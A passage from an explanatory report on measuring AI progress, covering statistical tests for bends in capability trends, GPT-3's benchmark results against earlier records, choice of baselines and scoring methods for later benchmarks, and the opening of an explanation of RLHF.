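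The objection rules out calling one jump "twice as big" as another without saying on which scale. It is weaker against a claim about a sharp bend, because smoothly stretching a scale can turn a straight line into a curve but not into a corner. However, the scale itself can have a corner at the point where the leading models become too good for one group of benchmarks to measure and a newer group replaces it. An analyst who finds a bend should check whether it falls there.

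### Fitting a line that bends

Once the scale is settled, the usual test for a change of slope compares a straight line with a line that bends once:

y = a + bt + c × max(0, t − τ)

Here t is the date and τ is the breakpoint. The slope is b before the breakpoint and b + c after it. A computer tries many breakpoints and keeps the one with the smallest sum of squared errors.

The bent line can never fit worse than the straight one, because c can be zero. A better fit is therefore no evidence until the analyst has allowed for the extra flexibility. One common way is the Bayesian information criterion, or BIC:

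BIC = n × ln(S / n) + k × ln(n)

where n is the number of models, S the total of squared errors and k the number of values that the computer estimated. A lower BIC is better. The straight line has two such values and the bent line four, including the breakpoint. With 20 models, the bent line must cut the squared errors by about 26% to win, and with ten models by about 37%.

*I'm confused by the change in the METR trend*, a post on the forum LessWrong, applies this test to METR's time horizons and finds that it favours the bent line. A commenter objected that the BIC implicitly assumes how likely a bend was before seeing the data. The commenter preferred to state those odds openly, for example as four to one in favour of a straight line, and then update them on the data. The two approaches are similar, because a BIC difference can be converted into odds. A difference of 6 corresponds roughly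 to evidence of 20 to 1, which would turn the commenter's starting odds into five to one in favour of the bend.

The date of a bend is often much less certain than its existence. When the breakpoint was fitted repeatedly, the middle half of the dates fell between February and May 2024, but one in twenty fell at the start of 2023 or earlier. With that much spread, the date alone can't show which of two techniques caused a speed-up if developers adopted them a few months apart.

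### Scanning for the date

A different test, named after the economist Gregory Chow, fits entirely separate lines before and after a given date. The lines don't have to meet, so the test can pick up a jump as well as a change of slope. It uses the statistic

F = [(S₁ − S₂) / 2] / [S₂ / (n − 4)]

where S₁ is the total of squared errors around a single line and S₂ the total around the two separate lines. A large F means that splitting the data helps a lot.

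Chow's test assumes that the analyst chose the date in advance. People who date progress from a landmark model often violate this assumption, because they picked the landmark because scores rose after it. In a Chow scan, the analyst tries every eligible date and takes the largest F. The largest of many F values is more likely to be high by chance than a single one, just as the best of 20 scores is, so the usual thresholds for F are too low.

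Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) handled this by simulation in *TasteVal*. They shuffled the errors around a single line and added them back to it to create 3,000 artificial series with no break, then ran the full scan on each. The p-value is the share of these series with an F at least as large as the real one, which is the chance of seeing so strong a break when there is none.

Jaffe and Sherburn's benchmark tests how well models design machine-learning experiments, and they scored the same runs in two ways. One score compares how much computing a model and a human expert needed to reach the same result. Its largest F was 26.5, at the release of GPT-5.2 in December 2025, with a p-value below 0.001, and its doubling time fell from 14 months to three. The other score compares only the quality of the final results. Its largest F was at the same date but was only 7.2, with a p-value of 0.12, so they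 kept a single trend for this score.

Both results can be right. Newer models may have become much quicker at finding good solutions while the solutions improved at the old pace. Reporting only one of the two scores would therefore be misleading about whether progress had sped up. The date of the break was again uncertain. When the researchers resampled the tasks and runs, the break fell in December 2025 in only 48% of cases, and in most of the rest it fell on nearby releases.

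### How often the tests raise false alarms

The true trend for real models is unknown, so nobody can count how often a test is wrong. Ho and colleagues therefore simulated data with a known trend. In a typical simulation, they spread 600 imaginary models over ten years and had capability rise at a steady pace until 2027, when the pace doubled. Benchmark difficulty kept rising at the original pace. Each model took a random quarter of the 30 benchmarks. The researchers then estimated the index from the scores alone, fitted a bent line to the leading models, and counted a speed-up as detected if the ratio of the later slope to the earlier one exceeded a set threshold.

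With moderate noise, a doubling in the speed of progress became detectable within two to three months when all models sped up. Noise made the most difference. Raising it from half the baseline to four times the baseline made detection take about four times as long. Detection was 27% faster when every model sped up than when only a quarter did.

The same procedure also found speed-ups in simulations where the pace was constant. Its false alarm rate averaged 38% and ranged from 14% to 54%, depending on the noise and the length of the period. Ho and colleagues recommend using the method alongside other evidence to flag possible speed-ups that deserve a closer look.

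A test with a false-alarm rate of 38% can raise more false alarms than real ones. Suppose that progress doubles its speed in 20 of 100 periods, and that the test detects all 20. It will also raise about 30 false alarms in the other 80 periods, so only two alarms in five will be real. Real data may be harder still, because researchers design new benchmarks with current models in mind, whereas the simulated benchmarks grew steadily more difficult and the simulated models took a random selection of them. When Ho and colleagues applied the method to real models, it put a break in the spring of 2024, a result that needs the kind of outside support they recommend.

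One safeguard is to test each trend on data that wasn't used to fit it. Epoch AI fitted eight kinds of trend, including straight, bent and smoothly accelerating ones, to the early part of each series and measured how well each trend predicted the following months. It then added the next observation and repeated the process. A bend that only fits noise in the early data should predict later months badly.

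One of the eight trends had separate lines for reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer, and for all other models. An analyst can then measure a one-off jump between the groups separately from a difference in slope, and the split depends on the type of model instead of a date picked by computer. On the measures where progress had sped up, this version predicted best overall, but on any single measure several smoothly accelerating curves also did well. Epoch AI concluded that it could not determine a precise growth rate.

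## Did GPT-3 raise the best scores when it appeared?

GPT-3 raised the record on a few benchmarks in May 2020 and fell short of it on most. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, OpenAI's paper introducing the model, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) compared its scores with the best earlier results they could find. Most of those results came from fine-tuned models, whereas GPT-3 had only the solved examples in its prompt, usually 10 to 100.

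| Benchmark | Task | Earlier record | GPT-3, few-shot | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAMBADA | Guess the last word of a passage | 68.0 | 86.4 | +18.4 |
| PIQA | Physical common sense | 79.4 | 82.8 | +3.4 |
| TriviaQA | Trivia questions | 68.0 | 71.2 | +3.2 |
| HellaSwag | Pick the right ending for a story | 85.6 | 79.3 | −6.3 |
| Winogrande | Work out what a pronoun refers to | 84.6 | 77.7 | −6.9 |
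| SuperGLUE | Eight tests of language understanding | 89.0 | 71.8 | −17.2 |
| ARC Challenge | School science questions | 78.5 | 51.5 | −27.0 |
| RACE-h | High-school reading comprehension | 90.0 | 46.8 | −43.2 |
| DROP | Reading questions that need arithmetic | 89.1 | 36.5 | −52.6 |

Part of GPT-3's large gain on LAMBADA came from the prompt. When a model is only continuing text, nothing indicates that the next word must end the passage, so some of its predictions are words that would continue the sentence. Brown and colleagues turned the task into a fill-in-the-blank exercise and included solved examples, which could indicate that the answer was a single word. Without the examples, GPT-3 scored 76.2%, about eight points above the record. The new format added another ten points. With it, even a version of GPT-3 with 2.7 billion parameters beat the previous record holder, Microsoft's Turing-NLG,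 which had 17 billion.

Turing-NLG had gained only 1.5 points over a model half its size. GPT-3 was ten times as big as Turing-NLG, or about 3.4 doublings, so the same gain per doubling would have raised the record to roughly 73%. GPT-3's score without examples is a little above that, and its few-shot score is far above it. The estimate is weak, though, because it extends a trend based on only two models.

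On TriviaQA, the size of the step depends on which earlier models are counted. GPT-3 scored 71.2%, which was 3.2 points above the earlier record of 68.0%. The system that held that record looked up passages in a store of 21 million documents before answering, while GPT-3 had to answer from memory. The best earlier model that also answered from memory scored 60.5%, so a curve limited to such models rises by 10.7 points.

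The PIQA record is the least certain. Brown and colleagues had tried to remove benchmark questions from the training data, but a bug left some in, and retraining the model would have cost too much. Instead, they retested GPT-3 on only the questions that shared no long string of words with its training data. This check flagged 29% of the PIQA questions, and GPT-3 scored three points lower on the rest. Subtracting three points would leave it about level with the old record. However, a model 25 times smaller, with much less room to memorise, showed a similar drop, so the flagged questions may have been easier. On LAMBADA, many passages really were in the training data, but the score on the unflagged ones was within half a point of the full score.

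GPT-3 also scored higher on two translation tests than the best systems trained for translation that Brown and colleagues could find. On a scale that measures overlap with human translations, it scored 39.2 against 35.0 from French into English, and 40.6 against 40.2 from German into English. Brown and colleagues didn't claim these as records, because they didn't know the translation literature well and suspected that better results existed.

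GPT-3 fell short of the best scores by widely varying amounts. Its SuperGLUE average was barely above the 69.0 of BERT-Large, a much smaller fine-tuned model. On one of the benchmark's eight tasks, choosing the likelier cause or effect of an event, it scored 92.0%, close to the record of 94.8%. On another, deciding whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, it scored 49.4%, no better than chance.

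### Few-shot and fine-tuned records as two curves

GPT-3 was new in how few examples it needed to do a task. BERT-Large had trained on 125,000 SuperGLUE examples, while GPT-3 was given 32 for each task in its prompt. Without further training, the same model also answered trivia questions, translated text and did arithmetic.

Because the models get such different amounts of help, each benchmark needs two best-so-far curves, one for all models and one for models that learn the task only from the prompt. GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model with 1.5 billion parameters, gives an earlier point on the prompt-only curve for two benchmarks. These are CoQA, which has questions asked during a conversation, and Natural Questions, which has questions people typed into Google.

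| Benchmark | GPT-2, prompt only | GPT-3, no examples | GPT-3, few-shot | Best fine-tuned model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoQA | 55 | 81.5 | 85.0 | 90.7 |
| Natural Questions | 4 | 14.6 | 29.9 | 44.5 |

The prompt-only curve jumps by 30 points on CoQA and 26 on Natural Questions, while the overall record doesn't move on either. GPT-3 made nearly all of the CoQA jump without solved examples in its prompt, but adding them accounts for more than half of the jump on Natural Questions. Even the prompt-only curve therefore reflects both a better model and the extra help from solved examples.

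Brown and colleagues left fine-tuning GPT-3 for later work, so neither curve shows how well it could have done with fine-tuning. A fine-tuned GPT-3 would probably have scored higher, though Brown and colleagues suspected that GPT models were less suited to fine-tuning than models that process text in both directions.

Switching from one curve to the other can make the best score appear to rise when it hasn't. For example, a later model that scored 80% on RACE-h from a few examples would be 33 points above GPT-3 but still ten points below the record that already stood in 2020.

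### Did its text prediction break the trend?

Language models learn by predicting text, so they can also be compared by their prediction error, which researchers often report as perplexity. A model with a perplexity of 20 is as uncertain about the next word, on average, as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely words. Among models that hadn't been trained on Penn Treebank, a collection of text that predates the modern internet, GPT-2 held the record with a perplexity of 35.8. GPT-3 lowered the record to 20.5.

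That is a fall of 43%, but the fall is smaller when measured in loss, which developers train models to reduce. Loss is the logarithm of perplexity, and it fell 16%, from ln 35.8 = 3.58 to ln 20.5 = 3.02. With only one earlier result to compare against, neither figure can show whether GPT-3 was ahead of schedule.

Brown and colleagues had better evidence on a different question, whether the loss was as low as one would expect for the computing power used. Earlier research at OpenAI had found that loss follows a power law,

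L = a × C^(−b)

where C is the amount of computation in training and a and b are constants. Every tenfold increase in computation then cuts the loss by the same percentage. Brown and colleagues trained eight models of different sizes, the largest being GPT-3, and added six tiny ones. The power law held for another two orders of magnitude beyond the earlier research, with at most a slight departure.

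A model can follow this law exactly and still produce a large jump in a best-so-far curve. Suppose that ten times the computation cuts the loss by 10%, so that a hundred times the computation cuts it by 19%. If developers make that hundredfold increase gradually over several years, the record improves gradually. If one company makes the whole increase at once, the record improves by 19% in a day. In both cases the models lie on the same line when loss is plotted against computation, but only the second case shows a jump when loss is plotted against time.

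GPT-3 was about eight months ahead of the trend in model size. The largest language model of GPT-3's general kind grew elevenfold in a year, from 1.5 billion parameters in February 2019 to 17 billion in February 2020. At that pace, a model with GPT-3's 175 billion would have appeared around January 2021. Parameters are only a rough guide to spending, because the cost also depends on how much text a model trains on. Gwern, in *The Scaling Hypothesis*, estimated that GPT-3 cost about $5 million to train and used only twice the computation estimated for AlphaGo Zero, which had mastered the board game Go three years earlier. That was a lot for a language model, but other AI projects had already spent on a similar scale.

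Spending explains the step in scores, but it doesn't change whether a score arrived early. AI Impacts counts the *Great Eastern* as a jump in ship size, even though the ship was far ahead of the trend because its backers paid for a far larger one. The power law is good evidence that OpenAI didn't need a new technique to produce the step.

### Was it just a bigger GPT-2?

Within days of GPT-3's appearance, the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist (2020) argued in a post called *GPT-3: a disappointing paper* that it was less of an advance than GPT-2. When GPT-2 came out, few people knew how much a larger model of this type could do. By 2020 everyone knew, and other groups had built bigger models too. Researchers had created SuperGLUE because such models had made the previous test too easy, yet GPT-3 scored far below the record on it. In practical work, nostalgebraist added, spending a few days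 preparing training examples usually gave better results than any prompting could.

This is mostly right about the overall records. But nostalgebraist gave little weight to the prompt-only curve because he had assumed that nobody would seriously use few-shot prompting in practice. In a later review of the post, nostalgebraist admitted being surprised by OpenAI's decision to sell access to GPT-3, and withdrew the complaint that the paper was about as uninteresting as such a paper could be. He stood by most of the other criticisms.

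One of those criticisms concerns how much GPT-3 learned from the examples it was given. On SuperGLUE, nostalgebraist saw scores rise with the first example and then stay almost flat, which suggested that the model was recognising a familiar task and learning little from the rest. Arithmetic raised the same doubt, because Brown and colleagues gave the model 50 solved sums, far more than someone who can add would need to recognise the task.

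The results on less familiar tasks look different. In one test, Brown and colleagues inserted a random punctuation mark or space between the letters of a word and asked GPT-3 for the original. It succeeded 8% of the time with no examples, 45% with one and 67% with 100. When they rotated the letters of a word instead, the scores were 4%, 22% and 38%. Text like this is rare on the internet, so the model was probably learning something from the prompt, and still learning after the first example. The objection is stronger for ordinary benchmarks, where there was less left to learn.

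A reply under the post, apparently from Gwern, called nostalgebraist "Reviewer #3", the proverbial referee who is never satisfied, for complaining that the paper hadn't concentrated on the right tasks. That doesn't answer the point about SuperGLUE. Gwern makes a more substantial argument in an essay, which agrees that GPT-3 didn't set a record on every task and that its loss fell as OpenAI had forecast. But Gwern had expected the gains to start tailing off by about 100 billion parameters, and was surprised that the old trend continued. Gwern thought the more important advance was GPT-3's ability to learn new tasks from a prompt, along with a leap in the quality and variety of its writing that the standard benchmarks largely missed.

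If the benchmarks missed the leap, a flat record is evidence neither for nor against it, so the claim needs some other measurement. Brown and colleagues came close to providing one when they asked people to tell short news articles written by models from articles written by humans, where guessing would be right half the time. Readers were right 76% of the time for the smallest model, 62% for one about the size of GPT-2, 55% for one with 13 billion parameters and 52% for GPT-3. Accuracy fell fairly steadily, with no sudden drop at GPT-3. But the test covered only one kind of writing, and because accuracy was already close to 50%, there was little room left for a leap to show.

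### Abilities that seem to appear suddenly

In the comments on nostalgebraist's post, the user dxu listed eight tasks on which performance seemed to rise sharply as the models grew. On several of them, the smaller models had scored near chance. dxu argued that flat results up to one size are weak evidence of how a larger model will perform, and that nostalgebraist therefore had no good reason to assume GPT-3's remaining weaknesses would persist. nostalgebraist thought the same graphs showed noise.

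Noise is a poor explanation for GPT-3's gains over the smaller models on at least two kinds of task. The 13-billion-parameter model solved two-digit addition and subtraction problems about half the time and every other kind of arithmetic problem less than 10% of the time. GPT-3 solved 80% of three-digit additions and 94% of three-digit subtractions. Each score comes from 2,000 problems, so the standard error is about one point or less. On the hardest part of ANLI, which tests whether one sentence follows from another, the smaller models scored at chance, while GPT-3 closed almost half the gap between chance and the record. The standard error on that test was about 1.2 points.

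A real difference between two models needn't mean a sudden change. There was no model between 13 billion and 175 billion parameters, so performance could have climbed smoothly across that gap without anyone seeing it. The scoring rule also makes the rise steeper, because an answer with one wrong digit gets no credit. Suppose a model's accuracy on each digit of a three-digit answer roughly doubles, from 45% to 93%. If errors in each digit are independent, the share of answers that are entirely right rises almost ninefold, from 9% to 80%.

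These jumps are also between models of different sizes that OpenAI announced on the same day, while a best-so-far curve tracks scores over time. OpenAI created the arithmetic tests for the paper, so there was no earlier record, and GPT-3's score would be the first point on the curve.

Some of GPT-3's shortfall in 2020 came from poor prompts, so low scores can be as misleading as sudden rises. GPT-3 had done no better than chance on a task about word meanings, even though Brown and colleagues tried several wordings. nostalgebraist expected prompting to keep failing on some tasks, including this one. According to another commenter, Matt Brockman later closed half the gap to the fine-tuned models with a better prompt and no extra training.

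### Who saw it coming?

Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who both research the risks of advanced AI, took up the argument in 2021 while debating how abruptly AI will advance. Christiano expects mostly gradual progress and said that GPT-3 was much closer to his expectations than to Yudkowsky's. Yudkowsky, who thinks that trends may break without warning, replied that people deserve credit for such a claim only if they make it beforehand, because once the results are in, they can always find a graph on which the results form a straight line.

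By that standard, the forecast for GPT-3's loss does well, because OpenAI's researchers had published the power law before they announced the model. Yudkowsky also credited Dario Amodei, a leader of the GPT-3 project, with predicting the success of GPT-2 and GPT-3. Christiano shared the worry about hindsight and offered to bet on future developments, but those bets couldn't settle who had been right about GPT-3.

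Before training GPT-3, Brown and colleagues thought it plausible that few-shot learning would improve strongly with size, because loss had done so. That expectation was much weaker than a forecast of 86% on LAMBADA or 80% on three-digit addition. People who call these abilities unforecast have a point, because the power law for loss doesn't specify when a model will learn to add. But the lack of a forecast doesn't mean that a forecast was wrong or that the abilities came early. Showing that an ability came early would require an earlier trend in that ability, and for several of the most striking ones, GPT-3's score was the first worth plotting.

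## What happens when GPT-3 is used as the starting point?

Five of the best-known language-model benchmarks came out in the year and a half after GPT-3: MMLU in September 2020, and MATH, HumanEval, TruthfulQA and GSM8K during 2021. GPT-3 was the newest large model, so their creators tested it or a closely related model. They also wanted tests that such a model couldn't already pass. For GSM8K, introduced in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) deliberately chose problems that were difficult for large models but not out of reach.

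A chart of one of these benchmarks usually starts with a low score for GPT-3 and then climbs steeply. It has no earlier scores, so it can't show whether progress sped up. AI Impacts' measure of how many years early a score came gives no result here either.

Researchers can partly fill the gap by testing older models on the new benchmark, but if those models do little better than guessing, their scores are almost no guide to how fast models had been improving. On MMLU, for example, two models from 2019, RoBERTa and ALBERT, scored 27.9% and 27.1% even after fine-tuning, where guessing would give 25%.

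### GPT-3 never held the MMLU record

Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding*, collected 15,908 multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to professional law. Before each question, they gave GPT-3 five solved examples from the same subject. They took as its answer the letter from A to D with the highest predicted probability of coming next.

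| Model | Parameters | Help with the task | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, three smaller versions | 2.7 to 13 billion | Five examples in the prompt | 24.9% to 26.0% |
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | Five examples in the prompt | 43.9% |
| UnifiedQA, smallest version | 60 million | Fine-tuned on other question sets | 29.3% |
| UnifiedQA, largest version | 11 billion | Fine-tuned on other question sets | 48.9% |

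Only the largest GPT-3 model did clearly better than guessing on MMLU, but UnifiedQA beat it with a sixteenth of the parameters, so a model of that size wasn't necessary. Even UnifiedQA's 60-million-parameter version did better than the smaller GPT-3 models. UnifiedQA had trained on thousands of questions from other datasets, though not on MMLU itself.

UnifiedQA is also slightly older than GPT-3. OpenAI's paper on GPT-3 already listed it as the record holder on ARC Challenge, the school science test. If models are dated by release, the best-so-far curve for MMLU therefore starts at UnifiedQA's 48.9%, and GPT-3 falls below it.

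OpenAI's official MMLU score for GPT-4 was 86.4%. That is 42.5 points above GPT-3 but 37.5 above the record, so using GPT-3 as the baseline adds five points to the gain. Both figures include gains that other models made before GPT-4. When Zheng and colleagues tested OpenAI's models under the same settings, the older code-davinci-002 scored 69.1% and GPT-4 scored 83.7%, so on their tests GPT-4 raised the record by at most about 15 points.

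GPT-3 is still a sensible baseline to compare with GPT-4 when measuring how far general-purpose models have come since 2020, because GPT-3 was itself general-purpose, while UnifiedQA was built to answer questions. UnifiedQA is the right starting point for measuring how far the best score has risen.

### Four benchmarks from 2021

GPT-3's position was similar on most of the other benchmarks. Without further training, GPT-3 had the best score in the original results on only one of the five, TruthfulQA.

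| Benchmark | GPT-3's score | How researchers tested it | Best rival at launch | Later score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 5.2% | Eight solved examples, final answer only | 6.9%, GPT-2 with extra mathematics training | 38.6%, GPT-4 |
| HumanEval | 0% | One attempt, checked by running the code | 37.7%, Codex-S | 99%, o4-mini |
| TruthfulQA | 58% | Prompt encouraging truthful answers, human judges | None higher | 79.5%, GPT-4, multiple choice |
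| GSM8K | 12.1%, measured in 2023 | Eight solved examples with working | Above 20.6%, fine-tuned GPT-3 | 92.1%, GPT-4 |

The GPT-4 scores are from 2023, so they are not current records. Epoch AI reports the HumanEval score for o4-mini, a 2025 reasoning model from OpenAI. It also reports a score of 93% on MMLU for o3, another OpenAI reasoning model.

The MATH benchmark consists of problems from high-school mathematics competitions. In *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset*, Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2021) trained GPT-2 models on millions of mathematics exercises and then fine-tuned them on the benchmark's training problems. After this training, even a GPT-2 with 0.1 billion parameters scored 5.4%, slightly more than GPT-3, which was 1,750 times as large but was given only eight examples.

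Written working, which later raised scores so much, did not help at this stage. When the largest GPT-2 wrote out a full solution before answering, its score fell from 6.9% to 5.3%, perhaps because one early mistake led to others. In Zheng and colleagues' tests, which asked for written working, the original GPT-3 scored 0.0% and GPT-4 scored 38.6%. The gain is therefore 38.6 points if both models use the same protocol, but 33.4 points if GPT-3 uses the one that suited it better. Either figure is defensible, but the larger one includes improvement in using written working.

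MATH and GSM8K had no earlier trend over time, so their creators looked at how scores rose with model size. Hendrycks and colleagues calculated that a model would need about 10³⁵ parameters to reach 40% on MATH. Cobbe and colleagues estimated that reaching 80% on GSM8K would take 10¹⁶, or about 57,000 times GPT-3's size. Both teams concluded that better methods would be needed. Within about two years, GPT-4 came close to the first target and passed the second. This is good evidence that something besides size had improved, but it doesn't show that the scores came early, because a trend in size doesn't predict when a score will be reached.

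Chen, Tworek and colleagues wrote HumanEval's 164 problems for *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021). They reported 0% for GPT-3, but the largest GPT-3-style model in their experiments had 12 billion parameters, not 175 billion. Zheng and colleagues later tested the full-size model, which also scored 0.0%.

GPT-J, an open model with only 6 billion parameters, solved about 11% of the problems, so size was evidently not what GPT-3 lacked. GPT-J's training data included code from GitHub, where programmers share their work. Chen and colleagues trained GPT models on far more of this code to make Codex, which solved 28.8%. They then trained Codex further on correct, self-contained functions to make Codex-S, which solved 37.7%.

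A chart that runs from GPT-3's 0% to o4-mini's 99% therefore includes nearly 38 points that OpenAI had already gained when it published the benchmark, mostly by training on code. In log-odds, any gain from 0% is infinite.

The original GSM8K results all came from fine-tuned models. Cobbe and colleagues trained versions of GPT-3 on 7,500 school mathematics problems with worked solutions, and gave them a calculator. A version with 6 billion parameters scored 20.6%, and the full-size one did considerably better. Adding a verifier, a second model trained to pick the most promising of 100 attempted solutions, helped about as much as making the model 30 times larger.

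The 12.1% for GPT-3 in the table comes from Zheng and colleagues, who didn't fine-tune the model. GPT-4 scored 80 points above that, 71.5 points above the small fine-tuned version, and less than 71.5 points above the actual 2021 record.

Some papers also use the name GPT-3 for a different model. *Large Language Models are Better Reasoners with Self-Verification* (2022) reports 13.8% on GSM8K for GPT-3 and 60.8% for InstructGPT, which OpenAI had trained with human feedback. But the paper identifies the InstructGPT model as code-davinci-002, which Zheng and colleagues classify as a base model trained on text and code. If that classification is right, readers who trust the paper's labels could wrongly attribute the 47-point gain to human feedback.

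For *TruthfulQA*, Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) wrote questions that some people get wrong because of a common misconception, such as what happens if you crack your knuckles a lot. They tried their first batch on GPT-3 and threw out the questions it consistently answered correctly, which left 437. They then wrote 380 more based on that experience, without testing them on GPT-3.

Keeping only the questions that a model gets wrong puts that model at a disadvantage. Suppose researchers write 1,000 questions, GPT-3 gets 600 right, and they keep the other 400. GPT-3 scores 0% on those. Another model that also gets 600 of the original questions right, including 200 of the 400 that GPT-3 missed, scores 50%. A chart would show a gain of 50 points between two models that did equally well on the original 1,000 questions.

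The real effect was smaller because Lin and colleagues kept the 380 untested questions and because GPT-3's 58% came from a different prompt than the one they filtered with. *Benchmark Inflation* (2024) found that two later GPT-3 models did significantly better on the unfiltered questions than on the filtered ones. That fits the expected bias but doesn't show how many points the original GPT-3 lost, and the model Lin and colleagues used is no longer available.

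The 58% also depends on what counts as truthful, since a model that replied "No comment" to everything would score 100%. GPT-3's answers were both true and informative only 21% of the time, compared with 87% for a human participant. GPT-4's 79.5% isn't comparable with the 58% because it comes from a multiple-choice version, on which the original GPT-3 scored 21.4%.

### Testing the original GPT-3 again

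A low baseline can also come from how researchers score the answers. On RACE-h, a high-school reading test with four choices per question, GPT-3 scored 45.9% in OpenAI's paper and 35.0% in Zheng and colleagues' tests, both with one solved example in the prompt.

OpenAI's researchers calculated how likely GPT-3 was to produce each of the four answers, adjusted for some answers being more common phrases than others, and chose the most likely. This method always produced a valid choice. Zheng and colleagues let the model write freely, and a program then searched its text for an option such as (A) or (B). If the program found none, it took the first character as the answer. A model that wrote out the right answer in words, without its letter, would usually get no credit.

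Zheng and colleagues chose this method partly because developers of closed models often don't reveal the probabilities that OpenAI's method needs. They also argue that following instructions is an important ability that should count towards the score. Counting it is reasonable for someone choosing a model to use, but on a reading test it means part of the rise since GPT-3 comes from models learning to answer in the expected format.

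The difference is even larger on HellaSwag, the story-ending test. GPT-3 scored 78.1% in OpenAI's paper and 22.8% in the later tests, slightly worse than guessing. The choice of baseline then matters more than anything GPT-4 did:

| Benchmark | GPT-4 | Gain over GPT-3, free-text score | Gain over GPT-3, OpenAI's score | Gain over the record before GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RACE-h | 91.8% | 56.8 | 45.9 | 1.8 |
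| HellaSwag | 92.4% | 69.6 | 14.3 | 6.8 |
| Winogrande | 86.7% | 38.7 | 13.5 | 2.1 |
| ARC Challenge | 94.9% | 59.0 | 41.7 | 16.4 |

All the GPT-3 and GPT-4 scores were obtained with one solved example, while the older records come mostly from fine-tuned models. None of the gains comes from a perfect comparison. In the middle column, the two models were scored by different methods, though this probably matters little for GPT-4, which rarely has trouble answering with a letter. The last column compares GPT-4 with models that had far more help on each task, so it understates how much general-purpose models had improved.

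The models may differ too. Zheng and colleagues used "davinci", the version of GPT-3 that OpenAI sold access to, and OpenAI hadn't said whether it was exactly the model in the paper. EleutherAI, a group that develops open language models, had earlier tested davinci by comparing the probabilities of the answers. Davinci scored 78.1% on HellaSwag without solved examples, against 78.9% in OpenAI's paper, and was within 1.4 points of the paper on three other benchmarks, so the two models were nearly the same at that time. Unless OpenAI later changed davinci a great deal, the scoring method and prompt explain most of the HellaSwag gap.

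### Charts that start every benchmark at the same level

People often want to show many benchmarks on one chart. In 2021, the creators of Dynabench, a platform for tests that change as models improve, published a widely copied chart of how quickly models had reached human level on one benchmark after another. Contextual AI, an AI company, updated it in *Plotting Progress in AI* (2023). Each benchmark's line starts at −1 and reaches 0 at human level:

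scaled score = (score − human score) / |starting score − human score|

The starting score is the best one in the paper that introduced the benchmark. For MMLU that is UnifiedQA's 48.9%, which is 40.9 points below the expert level of 89.8% estimated by Hendrycks and colleagues. GPT-4's 86.4% becomes −3.4/40.9, or −0.08. GPT-3 would be at −1.12, below the starting value of −1. Using the best early result is sound because it keeps people from exaggerating progress by starting from a weaker model.

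The formula leaves out the history before the benchmark. Every line starts at −1, whether the technology had been improving for decades or had only just begun to work. The time a line takes to reach 0 depends on how fast models improve and how hard the designers made the test. Models will probably reach human level sooner on a benchmark where they start 10 points below it than on one where they start 80 points below.

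The choice of human baseline also matters. On a sample of 20 MATH problems, a student who disliked mathematics got 40% and a three-time gold medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad got 90%. With 6.9% as the starting point, GPT-4's score of 38.6% would be at −0.04 if the student set the human level and at −0.62 if the medallist did. The benchmark would look nearly solved on the first chart, but with most of the distance still to go on the second.

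Contextual AI also noticed that the curves became slightly less steep after GPT-3, as researchers began testing models with few or no examples instead of fine-tuning them. Here, mixing few-shot and fine-tuned scores can hide progress rather than exaggerate it.

### From GPT-3 to GPT-4 to GPT-5

When GPT-5 came out in August 2025, people asked whether it was as big an advance on GPT-4 as GPT-4 had been on GPT-3. Epoch AI compared the two gains and found both dramatic. It used different benchmarks for each comparison because models had saturated most of the ones on which GPT-3 had a meaningful score. On MMLU, for example, GPT-4 scored 42 points higher than GPT-3, which left at most 14 points for later models to gain.

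For each period, Epoch AI looked for benchmarks that were widely cited at the time and hard for the earlier model. It calls this a naive comparison, meant to capture how people perceived the progress, and warns that choosing benchmarks is subjective.

Selecting tests on which the earlier model scored far below the maximum makes a large gain likely in both periods. It also makes the two gains look similar even when models improved much more in one period than in the other. Suppose models improve by 4 units of log-odds in the first period and 8 in the second, with the earlier model starting at 10% each time. The first gain takes the score from 10% to 86%, and the second from 10% to 99.7%. Progress in log-odds has doubled, but the gain in percentage points has grown only from 76 to 90. Two large gains are therefore good evidence that progress continued, but only weak evidence that it kept the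 same pace.

Epoch AI had no results for the original March 2023 version of GPT-4 on three benchmarks, so it used later versions as the baseline, including one from April 2024. It calls the resulting gains a loose lower bound, assuming the original would have scored no higher. That assumption is probably right for the April 2024 version but less safe for the June 2023 version, which Epoch AI used for the hardest MATH problems. Zheng and colleagues found that the June version scored 35.7% on MATH as a whole, lower than the March version's 38.6%.

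Despite these faults, the comparison can reveal new abilities that a fixed set of benchmarks can't. A user who already had GPT-4 gained little from a model that did slightly better on school mathematics, but a good deal from one that could solve problems GPT-4 couldn't. Tests that the old model fails are the right place to look for such abilities, but the size of the gain on them doesn't measure progress across all tasks.

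Epoch AI points to METR's time horizon, which measures GPT-3, GPT-4 and GPT-5 on one scale and so avoids a change of benchmarks. The time horizon grew 36-fold from GPT-3 to GPT-4 and 25-fold from GPT-4 to GPT-5. That is 5.2 doublings in about 33 months, then 4.6 in about 29, or roughly one doubling every six months in both periods.

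## How much did human-feedback training add between GPT-3 and GPT-4?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) contributed little to the gains between GPT-3 and GPT-4 on most standard benchmarks. OpenAI used RLHF on GPT-4 and not on GPT-3, but the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) gives scores on these benchmarks for GPT-4's base model, before any RLHF. The base model scored 86.4% on MMLU, 42.5 points above GPT-3, so RLHF had no part in that gain. RLHF mainly changed how well models responded to ordinary requests, which most benchmarks don't measure.

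### How RLHF works

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) describes how OpenAI turned GPT-3 into InstructGPT. About 40 contractors first wrote good responses to about 13,000 prompts, many of which came from OpenAI's customers. The researchers then used ordinary supervised fine-tuning to train GPT-3 on these responses.

Next, the researchers collected between four and nine model responses to the same prompt, and a contractor ranked them. Ranking four responses gives six pairs to compare, and ranking nine gives 36. With rankings for about 33,000 prompts, the researchers trained a reward model, a second language model that reads a prompt and a response and gives the response a score, r. For each pair, training reduces

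loss = −ln σ(r₁ − r₂)

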